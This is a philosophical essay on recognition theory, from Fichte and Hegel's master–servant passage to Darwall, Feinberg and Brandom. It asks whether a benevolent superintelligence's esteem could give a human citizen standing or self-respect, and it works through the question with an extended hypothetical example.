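# Recognition theory and whether a superior being's regard can confer standing

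## What are recognition and standing, and what is being asked?

Recognition theory is a body of moral and social philosophy about how people depend on acknowledgement from one another. It comes from the German philosophers Johann Gottlieb Fichte and Georg Wilhelm Friedrich Hegel. Fichte argued in 1796 that a person becomes conscious of being free only when another free being addresses him as free, and Hegel built on the idea in the decades that followed. Their modern successors hold that acknowledgement from others helps people come to respect themselves, but only if they acknowledge those others in turn.

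Recognition theory developed around relations between humans. It is less clear what follows when one party is vastly superior, such as a god or a superintelligence (an artificial mind that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains). Such a being might think well of people, or even love them. Whether its regard could give them standing or self-respect, and whether they could be its friends or partners, depends a good deal on what those words mean.

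### Recognising a person

In the sense that matters here, a recogniser takes someone to have a certain status, such as that of a free agent, and treats them accordingly. In everyday English, "recognise" often just means "identify", and the French philosopher Paul Ricoeur counted 23 different uses of the verb, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recognition*. A border guard who matches every traveller to the right passport but herds them all like cattle has identified them without recognising them as free agents.

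Recognition has a normative side and a psychological one. On the normative side, the recogniser accepts limits on how he may treat the other person. On the psychological side, people whom everyone around them depicts as inferior find it harder to see their lives and projects as worth anything, which is why the philosopher Charles Taylor called recognition a "vital human need". One side can be present without the other. Someone may have a status that nobody around her acknowledges, and someone else may feel thoroughly acknowledged by people who are only humouring him.

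Most theorists use "recognition" to mean mutual recognition, in which each party recognises the other and knows itself to be recognised. In this narrow sense, only a being that can give recognition can properly receive it, and two people who recognise each other can each hold the other to account. The philosopher Arto Laitinen has described a wider notion, adequate regard, which means responding rightly to a valuable feature of something, whether or not it can respond in turn. A person can show adequate regard for an animal or a forest, so a superior being could show it to humans without supposing that they had anything to give back. "Regard" on its own is broader still and covers any favourable attitude toward someone, from respect to mere fondness.

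### Standing

Standing is the authority to make claims on others, to object, and to hold them to account. The American philosopher Stephen Darwall has done most to explain it. In *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint*, Darwall (2007) imagines a man treading on somebody's foot. The victim might get him to move by wincing. If the man is sympathetic, he sees that the pain is bad and that he is well placed to stop it. That reason would apply to anyone else who could stop the pain, and the victim need not speak to give it. Or the victim might demand that the man move. The man can accept this second kind of reason only if he accepts the victim's authority to demand it, and then he must also accept that the victim has grounds for complaint if he stays.

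Darwall also imagines a man who carefully avoids stepping on other people's feet and gives the rule against it more weight than any other consideration, but denies that he is accountable to anyone, even God, for following it. On Darwall's account, this man does not respect his neighbours as persons, because he grants them no authority to demand anything of him. A powerful being could likewise treat people impeccably, out of principle, without regarding them as having any standing.

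The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg had earlier imagined a whole world in that condition. In *The Nature and Value of Rights*, Feinberg (1970) called it Nowheresville and gave it as much kindness as human nature would bear, and a sense of duty, but no rights. Its inhabitants receive good treatment as a gratuity. A servant who has done splendid work may deserve a reward, in the sense that one would be fitting, but if none comes he has no complaint and does not even feel aggrieved. Feinberg then added a sovereign and supposed that everyone owes every obligation to him or to God above him. The sovereign can harm his subjects but cannot wrong them, since they have no claims against him. The inhabitants lack the activity of claiming, which Feinberg thought had much to do with self-respect, with being able "to look others in the eye".

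### Respect, esteem and love

People say that everyone deserves respect, and also that some people have lost it. Darwall argued, in a 1977 article that nearly all later writers start from, that the word names two attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Respect* (2003) describes recognition respect as a disposition to give some fact about a thing its proper weight in deciding what to do, and to limit one's conduct accordingly. People can respect laws, feelings or dangerous animals in this way, but the important case is giving proper weight to the fact that someone is a person. The entry describes appraisal respect as thinking highly of someone, chiefly for their moral character, and says that it comes in degrees.

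Here, "respect" on its own means recognition respect for persons, which is acknowledging someone's standing regardless of merit. "Esteem" means a favourable judgement of someone's qualities or achievements, which includes appraisal respect and admiration for talent and skill. A judge can despise the man in the dock and still respect him by hearing his defence and giving her reasons. A slaveholder can sincerely esteem the work of a carpenter he owns without respecting him.

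Not everyone accepts Darwall's division. In *A Short History and Theory of Respect*, Roberto Mordacci prefers to separate hierarchical from egalitarian respect, and argues that the hierarchical notion is more basic and the egalitarian one is mainly an achievement of the Enlightenment. Clara Lingle objects that Darwall never explains why his two attitudes are both kinds of respect. In *Rethinking Respect*, she proposes that respect in its basic form is an inclination to see things from another person's perspective because one values that perspective, together with an openness to its influence. She describes a man who admires a virtuous woman but does not care what she thinks of him. Lingle argues that he may rate her highly but does not respect her, since people want the approval of those they respect. Her case rests on intuitions about examples like this one, and Darwall's distinction is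 still more useful for keeping standing apart from merit. But her account helps explain why asking for an opinion shows little respect if no answer could make any difference, which may be the case when the one who asks has already foreseen every answer.

Love, by contrast, attaches to a particular person, nobody can claim it as a right, and it tends to survive the discovery of faults. It can also get in the way of respect. Darwall (2006), in *The Value of Autonomy and Autonomy of the Will*, describes a middle-aged woman whose parents press her to eat her broccoli when she visits, despite her protests. The parents may have weighed everything, including how much her independence contributes to her happiness, and correctly concluded that she would be better off eating it. Darwall argues that they still fail to respect her, because the decision is hers and they have treated it as a question about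 her welfare.

The German philosopher Axel Honneth included these kinds of attitudes in a theory of how people come to relate to themselves. In *Patterns of Intersubjective Recognition*, Honneth (1995) pairs love with self-confidence, legal rights with self-respect, and social esteem with self-esteem. A child who can rely on a carer's affection learns to trust its own needs and to be alone without fear. Self-respect is a person's secure sense of having standing. Legal rights give people something they can publicly invoke, and each time they do so they have evidence that others count them as responsible agents. Self-esteem is a person's favourable judgement of their own qualities or achievements. Legal rights of this sort belong to everyone equally and have no degrees, whereas people are esteemed for what distinguishes them from others, which requires both sides to share some values for measuring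 a contribution.

The evidence for these pairings is uneven. For love, Honneth could cite clinical research, including René Spitz's observation that infants who lost maternal care became severely disturbed even when carers met all their physical needs. For rights and self-respect, he concedes that the link is at first only conceptual, and that self-respect is hard to observe except where people visibly lack it. His main evidence is the writing of the American civil rights movement in the 1950s and 1960s, which regularly described the crippling shame of living without equal rights. This is good evidence that exclusion by fellow citizens does damage, but it doesn't show whether acknowledgement by a superior being would repair or prevent that damage.

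### Four ways to be superior

"Superior" has several meanings, and many bad arguments shift between them. Here, a superior being is one that far exceeds humans in ability and usually in power. Ability means doing things well, such as proving theorems or running a health service. It can earn esteem, and in a contest it calls for the wary respect a tennis player has for an opponent's backhand.

Power is the capacity to bring things about and to open or close other people's options. The fitting response to power alone is caution. Feinberg used the German word *Respekt* for the watchful attitude that a new sailor should have toward the sea and that a child may have toward an abusive parent. Power also makes domination possible. A person is dominated when someone else has unchecked power to interfere with them, even if that power is never used.

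Authority is the right to direct others, and a person can have power or ability without having that right. A robber with a gun can make a traveller hand over his purse, but as Feinberg observes, the robber demands the money without claiming that it is his. Even the best doctor in a hospital has no right to operate on a patient who refuses.

Greater moral worth might mean having a better character or counting for more morally. A saint has a better character and deserves more esteem for it. Immanuel Kant denied that any person counts for more than another, because he thought every rational being has a dignity that does not depend on rank, achievement or virtue. Someone could reject Kant's view and hold that a vastly greater mind matters more than a human one, but they would need to argue for that, and then argue separately that it gives the greater mind a right to rule.

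In human societies these advantages usually, but not always, occur together. In *Durable Social Hierarchies*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson gives the example of women who married into wealth under the old law of coverture. They were highly esteemed compared with workers but powerless in relation to their husbands. Even a husband's sincere and constant admiration would have given such a woman no means of refusing him anything. (Anderson uses "standing" in a different sense, to mean how far third parties take a person's interests and outlook into account.)

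### Mara and the superintelligence

The discussion below uses one example throughout. A benevolent superintelligence governs a country where the hospitals work, the courts are fair and nobody goes hungry. Mara, a citizen, plans bus routes in a medium-sized town. The superintelligence knows her far better than it could from a file. It sincerely praises one of her routes because the route is good, and it asks for her opinion before closing a depot. It can also overrule her, about the depot and about her own life, and nobody can overrule it. In this example, the superintelligence has superior ability and power, but not necessarily a right to govern or greater moral worth. It also has attitudes, though whether any actual machine does is a separate question.

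Mara plainly has its esteem, and perhaps something like its love, but does its regard give her standing? Suppose that it closes the depot against her advice and kindly explains why. The explanation may be a courtesy, like a reward in Nowheresville, or something she could have insisted on. The story so far fits either reading, and good government does not settle which is right. In *The Pecking Order* (reviewed in Wilson 2024), the political philosopher Niko Kolodny argues that people would still have reason for concern about an ideal state that met all their claims to a better life, because some would still stand above others in power and authority. He allows that various things can soften the complaint, such as the two parties also meeting as equals in some other relationship.

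Whether the superintelligence gives Mara grounds for self-respect is a separate question. Its praise might make her feel secure while she is mistaken about her standing. Or she might have standing from another source, such as her fellow citizens or simply being a person, and be entitled to self-respect whatever it thought of her. If Honneth's pairings are right, praise for a bus route primarily supports self-esteem rather than self-respect. Whether the two of them could be friends, or partners with a joint say in what they do together, is also a separate question, since citizens can have full standing against a government without any friendship, and people do become fond of those who can overrule them.

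At first sight, the superintelligence seems to be the best possible source of recognition. Praise is worth more from a competent judge, and very little from a flatterer or someone who is afraid to disagree. Hegel uses this idea in his story of a master whom only a slave acknowledges. The superintelligence has no need to flatter Mara and no reason to fear her. It understands bus routes better than any of her colleagues and notices everything she has done well.

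A good owner, though, knows his dog well. He praises it sincerely, lets it choose the path through the woods, and pulls it back at the road for its own good. The philosopher Robert Sparrow has used this comparison to argue against rule by even a friendly AI. Everything the superintelligence does for Mara has a counterpart in what the owner does for the dog. Unlike the dog, Mara can understand the praise, dispute the reasons and say that the decision was hers to make. But the superintelligence could know this about her, and even like her for it, without ever thinking it had to answer her.

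## What does Hegel's master–servant argument show?

In *The Phenomenology of Mind* (1807), Hegel gives the best-known argument that recognition fails between unequals. He describes two people who fight until one becomes the master and the other his servant, and he argues that the master's victory spoils the recognition he fought for. This part of the story is about the master's disappointment, though readers often take it to show that only equals can give each other recognition worth having. Mara, who lives under a superintelligence that thinks well of her, is much more like the servant, who lacks recognition for a different reason.

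Hegel told versions of the story between 1802 and 1831, according to *Masters Servants and Mediation*, but the debate described here concerns nineteen paragraphs of the 1807 book. Translators call the two figures lord and bondsman, master and servant, or master and slave.

### From the fight to the workshop

Hegel starts with how recognition would work if nothing went wrong. He describes "self-consciousnesses", roughly beings that have some idea of who they are and want to see it confirmed. Each takes itself to be free. Another self-consciousness could confirm this, but it has a will of its own, so it has to cooperate. "Action from one side only would be useless," Hegel writes, because it takes both of them to bring about the result. Each does what it demands of the other, but only so far as the other does the same, and each knows that this is happening. A handshake has a similar structure,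 since one person can hold out a hand or grab somebody else's, but both have to take part for it to be a handshake.

When two people first meet, each is sure that he himself is free but sees the other as just another living thing. To show that he is more than that, each has to show that he can let go of life, so he risks his own. He also tries to kill the other, whose life he values no more than his own. But killing the other defeats his purpose, because a dead opponent cannot acknowledge him. If both die, neither is left to be certain of his own freedom. Hegel concludes that self-consciousness needs life as much as it needs independence.

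Both fighters therefore have to survive, which happens when one of them gives in and becomes the servant. The servant has clung to life, and Hegel calls this attachment the chain by which the master holds him. The master makes him work on things and enjoys the products without having to struggle with the materials. The servant now treats himself as unimportant, just as the master treats him, and whatever he does is really the master's doing. This meets part of what recognition requires, but Hegel says the master would also have to do to himself what he does to the servant, and the servant would have to do to the master what he does to himself. Because only the servant gives way, the recognition is "one-sided and unequal". It also fails to give the master what he wanted, which was for an independent being to confirm his independence, because his victory has made the only person who could confirm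 it dependent on him.

Hegel then argues that the servant does better than his position suggests. The servant has feared for his whole existence, not just part of it, and this fear has unsettled everything he took to be fixed. Serving the master extends this into daily life, where he repeatedly sets aside his own wants. But fear and obedience alone would not make him aware of his own independence; he gains that awareness through work. The master uses things up, so his satisfaction disappears with them, whereas the servant has to hold back his desire and give the thing a lasting shape. A cabinet-maker who looks at a finished cabinet sees his own activity in an object that no longer needs him. Even though he built it to somebody else's order, he finds that he has a "mind of his own".

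Hegel insists that the servant needs fear, service and work together. Fear stays "inward and mute" unless the servant also works, and work without fear produces only a certain cleverness within a limited range and obstinacy (*Eigensinn*, a pun on *der eigene Sinn*, a mind of one's own). The requirement of fear is hard to accept, because many people seem to have discovered their own minds through work without first fearing for their lives, and Hegel gives no evidence that they were mistaken. By the end of the passage, the master still has not recognised the servant, who has gained a sense of himself from the things he made.

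### Kojève and the master's impasse

The passage owes much of its fame to Alexandre Kojève, a Russian-born philosopher whose Paris seminar of 1933–39 influenced Jean-Paul Sartre, Jacques Lacan and many other French thinkers. In his lectures, published in English as *Introduction to the Reading of Hegel*, Kojève starts from the claim that distinctively human desire aims at other people's desires. A medal or an enemy's flag has no biological use, but people want it because others want it. Beneath such desires, he thinks, each person wants others to accept his value as something they value too.

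Kojève's master risked his life so that another man would recognise him, but he is recognised only by a slave, whom he regards as an animal or a thing. This cannot satisfy him, because he needs recognition from someone he thinks worthy of giving it. Another master would not give it, because a master by definition would rather die than acknowledge a superior. The master can sink into pleasure or die in battle, but he cannot live contentedly as a master, and Kojève calls his position "an existential impasse". Steffen Herrmann, in *Recognition and Disrespect*, quotes the philosopher Avishai Margalit's comparison with a football team that wants both to crush its rivals and to get credit for doing so, even though the rivals look less worthy the more heavily they lose.

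Hegel objects that the witness has become dependent, whereas Kojève objects that the master thinks the witness is beneath him. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alexandre Kojève* adds that the slave has no choice in the matter, and that affirmation counts for nothing unless he gives it freely. These objections do not always apply to the same person. A king may value the judgement of a courtier who owes him everything and despise a foreign ambassador who owes him nothing. The ambassador has the independence that Hegel's master was looking for, but the king values only the courtier's judgement. In every version, however, the problem lies with the person who gives the recognition.

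Kojève thinks the slave is better placed than the master to achieve mutual recognition. The slave already recognises the master as free, so only the master's recognition of him is missing. He cannot wait to be given it, a point Frantz Fanon later made about colonial rule. According to Kojève, the slave must impose himself on the master, which means overcoming the fear that made him a slave and taking up the fight again. Work prepares him for this because he changes himself as he changes his surroundings. Someone who has made an axe, for example, can use it to make a better one. The master only risks his life, which is the same act whether he fights with a stone axe or a machine gun.

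Kojève built a theory of all human history on this contest, ending with Napoleon and a state of equal citizens. Hegel's nineteen paragraphs are a narrow basis for so broad a theory. Riley (1981), in *Introduction To the Reading of Alexandre Kojève*, reports that even readers who find the interpretation one-sided regard Kojève's book as a modern classic. Magrì observes that, under Kojève's influence, many interpreters have treated the chapter as a free-standing essay about two independent people. McDowell (2015), in *The Apperceptive I and the Empirical Self*, proposes a more radical alternative. According to Peters, in *The Self-Sublation of Empirical Consciousness*, McDowell takes the master and the servant to be two elements in the self-consciousness of a single individual. If McDowell is right, Hegel is no authority for any claim about rulers and the people they rule, though Kojève's argument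 might still be a good one.

### Why the servant gives in

Most accounts make the master the hero, since he would rather die than give up his idea of himself. Herrmann thinks this heroic reading hides how badly both characters need acknowledgement, though he grants that it has some everyday appeal, because people admire someone who leaves a well-paid job on principle. He proposes a "subaltern" reading, from the position of the subordinate. On this reading, the person whose experience Hegel follows has already killed an opponent in a fight to the death and found that nobody was left to confirm anything about him. The next time he meets someone, he chooses to submit, because a master who looks down on him will at least acknowledge that he is there. His deepest fear is social death, a life in which he is invisible to everyone.

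This sequence of events depends partly on a translation. Herrmann relies on a version in which Hegel speaks of having "survived the struggle". J. B. Baillie's older translation and the English text of Kojève's lectures both have "underwent" at what appears to be the same point, and people who underwent a fight to the death may well have died in it. Hegel also says outright that the servant felt "the fear of death", which Herrmann has to take as a fear of something else. These doubts don't undermine his main point, which is that a person may accept a demeaning place because the alternative is to have no place at all.

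Herrmann also describes how such a person can come to embrace the role. Even the insult "you're nothing but a bondsman" grants him a minimal sort of existence, because it addresses him, and it offers him an identity. If nobody else supports his old idea of himself, he gradually adopts the new one, sometimes to the point of self-contempt. Rebellion then becomes very difficult, because he would be attacking his only source of recognition. A benevolent superior wouldn't insult him, but it could still assign a role. If Mara cared about no one else's opinion, she might come to see herself just as firmly as a delightful little planner of bus routes, because a being she admired had sincerely called her one.

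Herrmann also denies that unequal recognition must disappoint the master. A master may look down on his servant's way of life while regarding him as fundamentally an equal. He may acquire so many servants that their slight contributions add up. Or other masters may recognise him because he has servants, a possibility that Kojève himself mentions. These replies are weaker against Kojève than they seem. A master who sees his servant as fundamentally an equal has already given up the attitude that caused the impasse, and one whom other masters admire is getting his recognition from his peers. Acquiring more servants is a more direct challenge, and many rulers have seemed to enjoy having a crowd of admirers, but this reply works only if each servant's opinion already counts for something.

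### Recognition without authority

Stern (2021), in *Is Hegelian recognition second-personal?*, doubts that the two figures in Hegel's argument are fighting over authority. "Second-personal" is Darwall's word for relations that involve standing, so the question is whether recognition in Hegel's sense must involve standing. Terry Pinkard reads the fight as a struggle over authority, and Robert Brandom's reconstruction is similar. On Pinkard's account, each fighter wants the other to treat his projects as authoritative reasons for action but refuses to treat the other's projects the same way. The conflict ends only when they recognise each other's authority.

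Stern replies that Hegel explains why the two must fight in terms of life rather than authority. Each wants to show that he is more than an animal, and each needs to see that the other is too. J. M. Bernstein holds that they stake their lives to establish their authority, and Hegel's paragraph on the fight does not rule this out. Stern therefore relies on a much later episode in the book, in which a wrongdoer confesses to someone who has been condemning him. The wrongdoer expects the judge to admit that he is no better. The judge refuses, and Hegel calls him a "hard heart", but eventually the heart breaks and the two forgive each other.

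Stern argues that Hegel's judge, in forgiving, realises that he was never in a position to judge. He does not waive a judgement he was entitled to make, as a creditor might cancel a debt. If Stern is right, then in Hegel's fullest example of mutual recognition both parties give up their claim to authority over each other. Stern adds that this would hold even if Pinkard were right about the earlier fight. The fighters' problem would then be solved when they stopped claiming authority, rather than when they shared it.

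Stern suggests that to recognise someone is to see them as a complete individual, rather than to treat them as having authority, and he thinks this may have more to do with love than with respect. On this view, the servant lacks someone who sees him as more than a tool, and the wrongdoer lacks someone who sees him as more than his misdeeds. Stern still holds that recognition has to be mutual. A master who treats his servant as a tool must expect the servant to see him just as narrowly, as the person through whom he gets to be a servant, and so cannot hope to be seen for himself.

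Stern's reading of the confession is persuasive, but it does not settle what Hegel meant by recognition in other passages. The opening account of recognition mentions what each party demands of the other, and Stern accepts that Hegel elsewhere describes recognition between property owners in terms of authority. So Stern has a good case that Hegelian recognition need not include standing, but a weaker case that it never does.

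Even the modest version matters for Mara. The superintelligence could see her as an individual with a history, a temper and a talent for timetables, and she might still have no authority to object when it closed the depot. A superior being might also struggle to take part in the recognition that Hegel's wrongdoer seeks. Stern remarks that we could hardly call animals or gods sinners. A faultless being could not honestly say that it was no better than Mara, although a superintelligence that had closed the wrong depot could at least admit its mistake.

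### What carries over to a superior being

Hegel and these interpreters were writing about relations between people, so applying their arguments to a superintelligence requires inference. The easiest inference is that the master's failure gives no reason to think regard from above is worthless. The master's recogniser depends on him, has no choice, and does not count in his eyes. The superintelligence does not depend on Mara in this way, she has not compelled it to praise her, and she may well think it the best judge of bus routes she has ever met. Leaving aside how it came to have its attitudes, it has everything the master found missing in his servant.

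The master's problem would return if the superintelligence wanted recognition from Mara. It would have reason to wonder what her gratitude was worth, since she lives at its mercy and can't realistically withdraw her approval. It might then have its own reason to make people less dependent on it. But Kojève's master is desperate for recognition, and nothing guarantees that a superintelligence would want any. If it didn't, it could rule over dependent people indefinitely without reaching the master's impasse.

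The servant lacks recognition because the master doesn't give it. The obvious remedy is for the master to recognize the servant, and Kojève likewise says the slave needs only the master's half of mutual recognition. So the story hardly shows that a superior's recognition would be useless to a subordinate.

But not every kind of favourable regard would fill the gap. A master might grow fond of his servant, praise his cooking and give him a warmer room. By Hegel's standard, the recognition would still be one-sided, because the master would not do to himself what he does to the servant. He would still set limits for another person and accept none. To meet this standard in the depot, the superintelligence would have to accept limits on its own conduct comparable to those it places on Mara's. Mara would also have to recognise it in return, and her recognition would have to make a difference. If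 the superintelligence would treat her the same way whether or not she recognised it, all the action seems to come from one side. This is a more serious objection to regard from above than Kojève's impasse, because it applies even when the regard is sincere and the judge excellent.

Stern's argument for mutuality transfers less well. In Stern's example, the master's contempt limits what he can expect the servant to see. Suppose Mara thinks of the superintelligence as a clever appliance that runs the buses. Her low opinion would not limit what the superintelligence could see, and it might understand her perfectly. But she could not consistently feel that someone had recognised her if she believed that the praise came from an appliance. Stern makes a similar point in a note, saying that even if the servant could see the master fully, the master could not grasp this because he has reduced the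 servant to an object.

Another difficulty is that Hegel's inequality has little to do with ability. He never says that the future master is stronger or more intelligent, only that he is prepared to lose his life while the other holds on to his. Kojève insists that nothing predisposed either man to his role. Each could have acted otherwise, and the servant can still undo the result by overcoming his fear. Mara, by contrast, never lost a fight with the superintelligence, and she could not match its abilities by being brave. A machine that could restore itself from a copy might also have no life to risk, in which case it could not prove itself in Hegel's way.

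Hegel explains how one person comes to dominate another, so his argument bears more on the superintelligence's power than on its intelligence. Its power to overrule Mara about the depot may rest on laws and institutions that people set up and might be able to change without becoming any cleverer. Kojève extended the idea of mastery to God, whom he called a "sublimated" master. As Riley summarises him, he thought that Christianity left social distinctions as they were and offered equality only in a beyond, where everyone is enslaved to God and there are no other masters. Hegel himself takes up a person's relation to God later in the book, when he discusses what he calls the unhappy consciousness. Kojève's remark would apply to a superintelligence that everyone had to obey, but not to one that merely knew more than everyone and gave advice.

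The servant's discovery of his own mind through work may be the most useful part for Mara, because it does not depend on the master's opinion. Even if the superintelligence's praise gave her nothing, she could still stand at a bus stop and see her own thinking in the buses that arrive every ten minutes. But Hegel's master relies on the servant's labour to get the things he wants, which gives the servant a real task and perhaps some bargaining power. A superintelligence might not need anyone's work. It could plan every route faster and better than Mara, and let her plan hers because she enjoyed it.

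It is not clear that this would spoil the discovery. Mara's route would still be a lasting thing that she had shaped, but she would have made it without serving anyone, and Hegel thought service was essential. His case for that requirement is no stronger than his case for fear, and people do seem to find themselves in gardens and novels that nobody asked for. It would be worse if the superintelligence quietly corrected her route afterwards for the passengers' sake. Hegel's servant carries out another person's purposes, but he gives the thing its shape himself. After the correction, Mara would be admiring a timetable that had her name on it but reflected a mind other than her own.

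## Does recognition require equals, and equal in what?

If Hegel's readers are right that recognition requires equals, it matters whether the two parties must be equal in ability, power or authority. Two people can have equal authority to make demands on each other even if one is far more able or powerful.

Most theories of recognition require something closer to mutual accountability, in which each party has standing against the other, than to equality in general. Mutual accountability leaves room for large differences in skill and some differences in rank. A grandmaster plays far better than a beginner, but either can insist that the other move a piece he has touched. A lorry driver and a cyclist must both stop at a red light, even though the lorry could crush the cyclist. Authority is more complicated. Only the referee can send anyone off, but a player may still complain if the referee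 has taken a bribe.

### Fichte's summons

Fichte's *Foundations of Natural Right* begins with a puzzle about how anyone first becomes aware of being free. A person can't think of himself as acting unless he has some object to act on, and he can't grasp an object unless he already thinks of himself as active. Each moment of awareness needs an earlier one, so there seems to be nowhere to start. Fichte's solution is a summons (*Aufforderung*), an experience in which the object a person meets is itself a call to act. The summons limits the person because it comes from outside, but it doesn't force him to do anything in particular. He can answer it or ignore it, and Fichte thinks either choice is an exercise of freedom.

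A being that summons another must suppose that the other can understand the summons, or it would have no purpose. Fichte infers that the caller must itself have the concepts of reason and freedom. The caller must also restrain itself, leaving the recipient some choices that it could have settled by force. Fichte treats such restraint as the one unmistakable sign of reason, since a display of force might come from a natural mechanism. The recipient must then show restraint too, or the caller can't be sure that he is rational. Fichte writes, "One cannot recognize the other if both do not mutually recognize each other."

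None of this requires the two to be equally able or equally strong. Fichte says the summons is what people ordinarily call upbringing, which adults give to children. He also asks who brought up the first human couple. No human could have done it, so he concludes that a rational being of another kind did, and that this "spirit" looked after them until humans could bring up each other. The argument is weak, because the capacity to respond to reasons might have developed gradually, with no first couple. But it shows that Fichte thought a superior being could recognise humans, and that there would be no humans if one had not done so.

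Heikki Ikäheimo, in a chapter of Seelmann and Zabel's *Autonomie und Normativität* (2014), calls Fichte's model "basically asymmetric" and contrasts it with Hegel's, in which both parties start equally primitive and develop together. On Ikäheimo's reconstruction, summoning someone means inviting them to share authority over the norms of the interaction. A parent does this when she asks a toddler whether it is fair to take both biscuits. The toddler is not yet a free rational being but could become one, and the parent addresses that potential. *Fichte's Developmental View of Self-Consciousness* distinguishes two kinds of recognition in Fichte's book. Elementary recognition brings someone up to be a human being who can respond to reasons, and political recognition holds between people who respect each other's rights.

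Mara already responds to reasons, so she needs the political kind. When the superintelligence asks for her opinion about the depot, its question is a summons only if she has something to decide. On Ikäheimo's reading, the superintelligence would also have to give her a say in how the two of them settle such matters. If it kept control of all the rules, it would only be consulting her.

Fichte has more trouble explaining why the stronger party must issue a summons at all. He did not want anyone's rationality to depend on another person's good will, so he argued that consistency compels a rational being to treat another as rational once it sees what the other is. Ikäheimo objects that Fichte infers how someone must act from what he must believe. A man who ignores an infant he sees could become rational may be cruel, but it is hard to say what logical mistake he has made. A superintelligence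 could likewise know everything about Mara's freedom without addressing her as free.

Fichte also says that if one party breaks the relation and treats the other as an object, the victim may treat the offender as a mere thing until he behaves rationally again. In doing so she makes herself his judge, and in that respect "his superior", but she appeals to a law that holds for both of them and invites him to judge alongside her. Anyone in the right can claim this sort of superiority, including the weaker party. Mara could claim it against the superintelligence, although her claim would not restrain it.

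### From command to mutual recognition

Brandom (2015), in *A Spirit of Trust*, places Hegel at the end of a long dispute about where obligations come from. The oldest view is that they come from a superior's commands. The model was God, who stood at the top of a hierarchy that ran down through angels, kings and commoners to animals, plants and minerals. Early modern philosophers tried to explain what makes someone a superior. Thomas Hobbes derived God's right to command from his irresistible power. John Locke added that God had created the people he commanded. Richard Cumberland thought the right depended on benevolence, because God wishes his creatures well and knows what is best for them.

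Mara's ruler would do well by Cumberland's standard and perhaps by Hobbes's. It would fail Locke's, assuming people built it, because they would have the right to command as its makers.

The German jurist Samuel Pufendorf argued in 1672 that neither strength nor any other natural advantage is enough to oblige anyone to obey. The superior must also have done that person some "extraordinary good", or the person must have agreed to accept his direction. Mara's hospitals and courts seem to meet the first condition, but service alone seems a poor basis for rule. A stranger who pulls a man out of a river deserves thanks but doesn't gain the right to choose the man's career. Consent is a better basis because it comes from the person who will have to obey. Brandom considers it the more important of Pufendorf's two conditions because it makes the superior's status depend on the attitudes of subordinates.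 Nothing in the story so far suggests that anyone asked for Mara's consent.

In 1706 Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz accused Pufendorf of arguing in a circle "than which none was ever more manifest". Pufendorf says that a superior needs the right to command as well as power. But if every right and duty comes from a superior's command, the right to command must come from one too, and that command would bind people only if whoever gave it already had the right to give it.

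His objection succeeds against anyone who derives all obligation from commands. It doesn't show that superiors have no right to rule, and according to Brandom, Leibniz based that right on benevolence. But the objection implies that a superior is subject to some standard it did not create. The superintelligence could therefore be wrong to close the depot, however powerful it was. It doesn't follow that Mara could hold it to that standard. The sovereign in Feinberg's Nowheresville may violate a duty to God without giving any of his subjects grounds for complaint.

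Jean-Jacques Rousseau avoided the problem of the superior's entitlement by having the same person command and obey. "Obedience to a law one has prescribed for oneself is freedom," he wrote. On Brandom's account, Kant made this a test of whether an obligation is genuine. Another person's order is merely an exercise of power unless the recipient has bound herself to follow it. But she can't decide everything that her commitment involves. Someone who says that a coin is copper is committed to the claim that it would melt if heated above 1,085°C, whether or not she knows this. Kant thought that anyone who acts for reasons is similarly committed to acknowledging the dignity of rational beings.

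On Brandom's reading, Hegel holds that nobody can create an obligation alone. If someone were the only judge of what they had committed themselves to, they could let themselves off whenever they liked. In Hegel's view, people give each other the status of someone who can have rights and responsibilities. Each has authority over the other and is responsible to the other, whereas Rousseau and Kant had made each person responsible to their own authority.

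In *The Allegory of Mastery*, a lecture on the same part of Hegel, Brandom gives the example of a chess player who can choose whom to count as a good player. He can include everyone who knows the legal moves, or only grandmasters. But those people then decide whether he counts as one of them. If he sets a low standard, he will get their recognition easily, but it won't be worth much.

The example shows how two parties can share authority, but it could mislead us about a superior being. Being a good chess player depends on ability, so a beginner can't reasonably expect grandmasters to recognise her as one. Mara claims to be someone who can make commitments and hold others to theirs. She has to be capable of this, but she need not be as good at it as the superintelligence. Two people can make a binding promise to each other even if one has a much better memory.

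Brandom acknowledges that he, not Hegel, constructed this history, and that Hegel's own remarks on Pufendorf are perfunctory. The failure of the command theory also does not establish that obligation comes from mutual recognition. Thomas Aquinas held that God could not have made murder right, given the natures he had created, and such an objective standard would also escape Leibniz's circle. If Stern is correct that Hegelian recognition need not involve authority, Brandom's history explains only one kind of recognition, though it is the kind Mara needs to have standing.

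### Deriving self-recognition

In an earlier article, Brandom (2007), in *The structure of desire and recognition*, tries to explain why people need recognition from others in order to recognise themselves. Part of his answer is a short piece of logic. Write *xRy* for "*x* recognises *y*", and suppose that recognition has two properties:

- Symmetry: if *xRy*, then *yRx*.
- Transitivity: if *xRy* and *yRz*, then *xRz*.

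Now let *z* be the same individual as *x*. By transitivity, if *xRy* and *yRx*, then *xRx*. So if Mara and the superintelligence recognise each other, Mara recognises herself and the superintelligence recognises itself. Brandom adds in a note that this result requires everyone to recognise someone, because a hermit who recognised nobody would satisfy symmetry and transitivity without recognising himself.

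The derivation does not assume equal ability, so it works the same way whether *y* is Mara's sister or a mind a million times faster than hers. It does require Mara and *y* to recognise each other. If the superintelligence recognises Mara but she takes it for an appliance, the step from her to it is missing. If she recognises it but it thinks of her as livestock, the step back is missing. In either case, the derivation does not establish whether she recognises herself, although she might still do so through somebody else.

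Brandom's account of recognition does include a modest requirement about ability. In his starting example, one animal sees another eat a certain fruit and stop being hungry, and so becomes disposed to eat that fruit when it is hungry itself. It has treated the other as an authority on what counts as food. Brandom says that, in the most basic case, an animal can do this only if it also eats. The two therefore need some capacities in common, but they don't have to be equally good at finding fruit.

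This simple form of recognition is not transitive, because the animal that knows about fruit may not recognise anyone. Brandom therefore introduces "robust" recognition, in which someone treats another as able to recognise others. He argues that recognising a person in this way means accepting the authority of her acts of recognition, and so being committed to recognising whomever she recognises.

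This step is much easier to dispute than the logic. *Note VI*, a short commentary on Brandom published online, begins with the obvious objection that we can disagree with a friend who believes rocks have minds without doubting that the friend has one. The note replies that recognition is a way of treating someone, not just a belief. If the friend is deep in conversation with a rock, anyone who keeps talking to the friend will eventually have to include the rock or start to wonder what is wrong with the friend. The note compares this to a child's dinner party for toys, where it is hard to join in without being polite to the toys.

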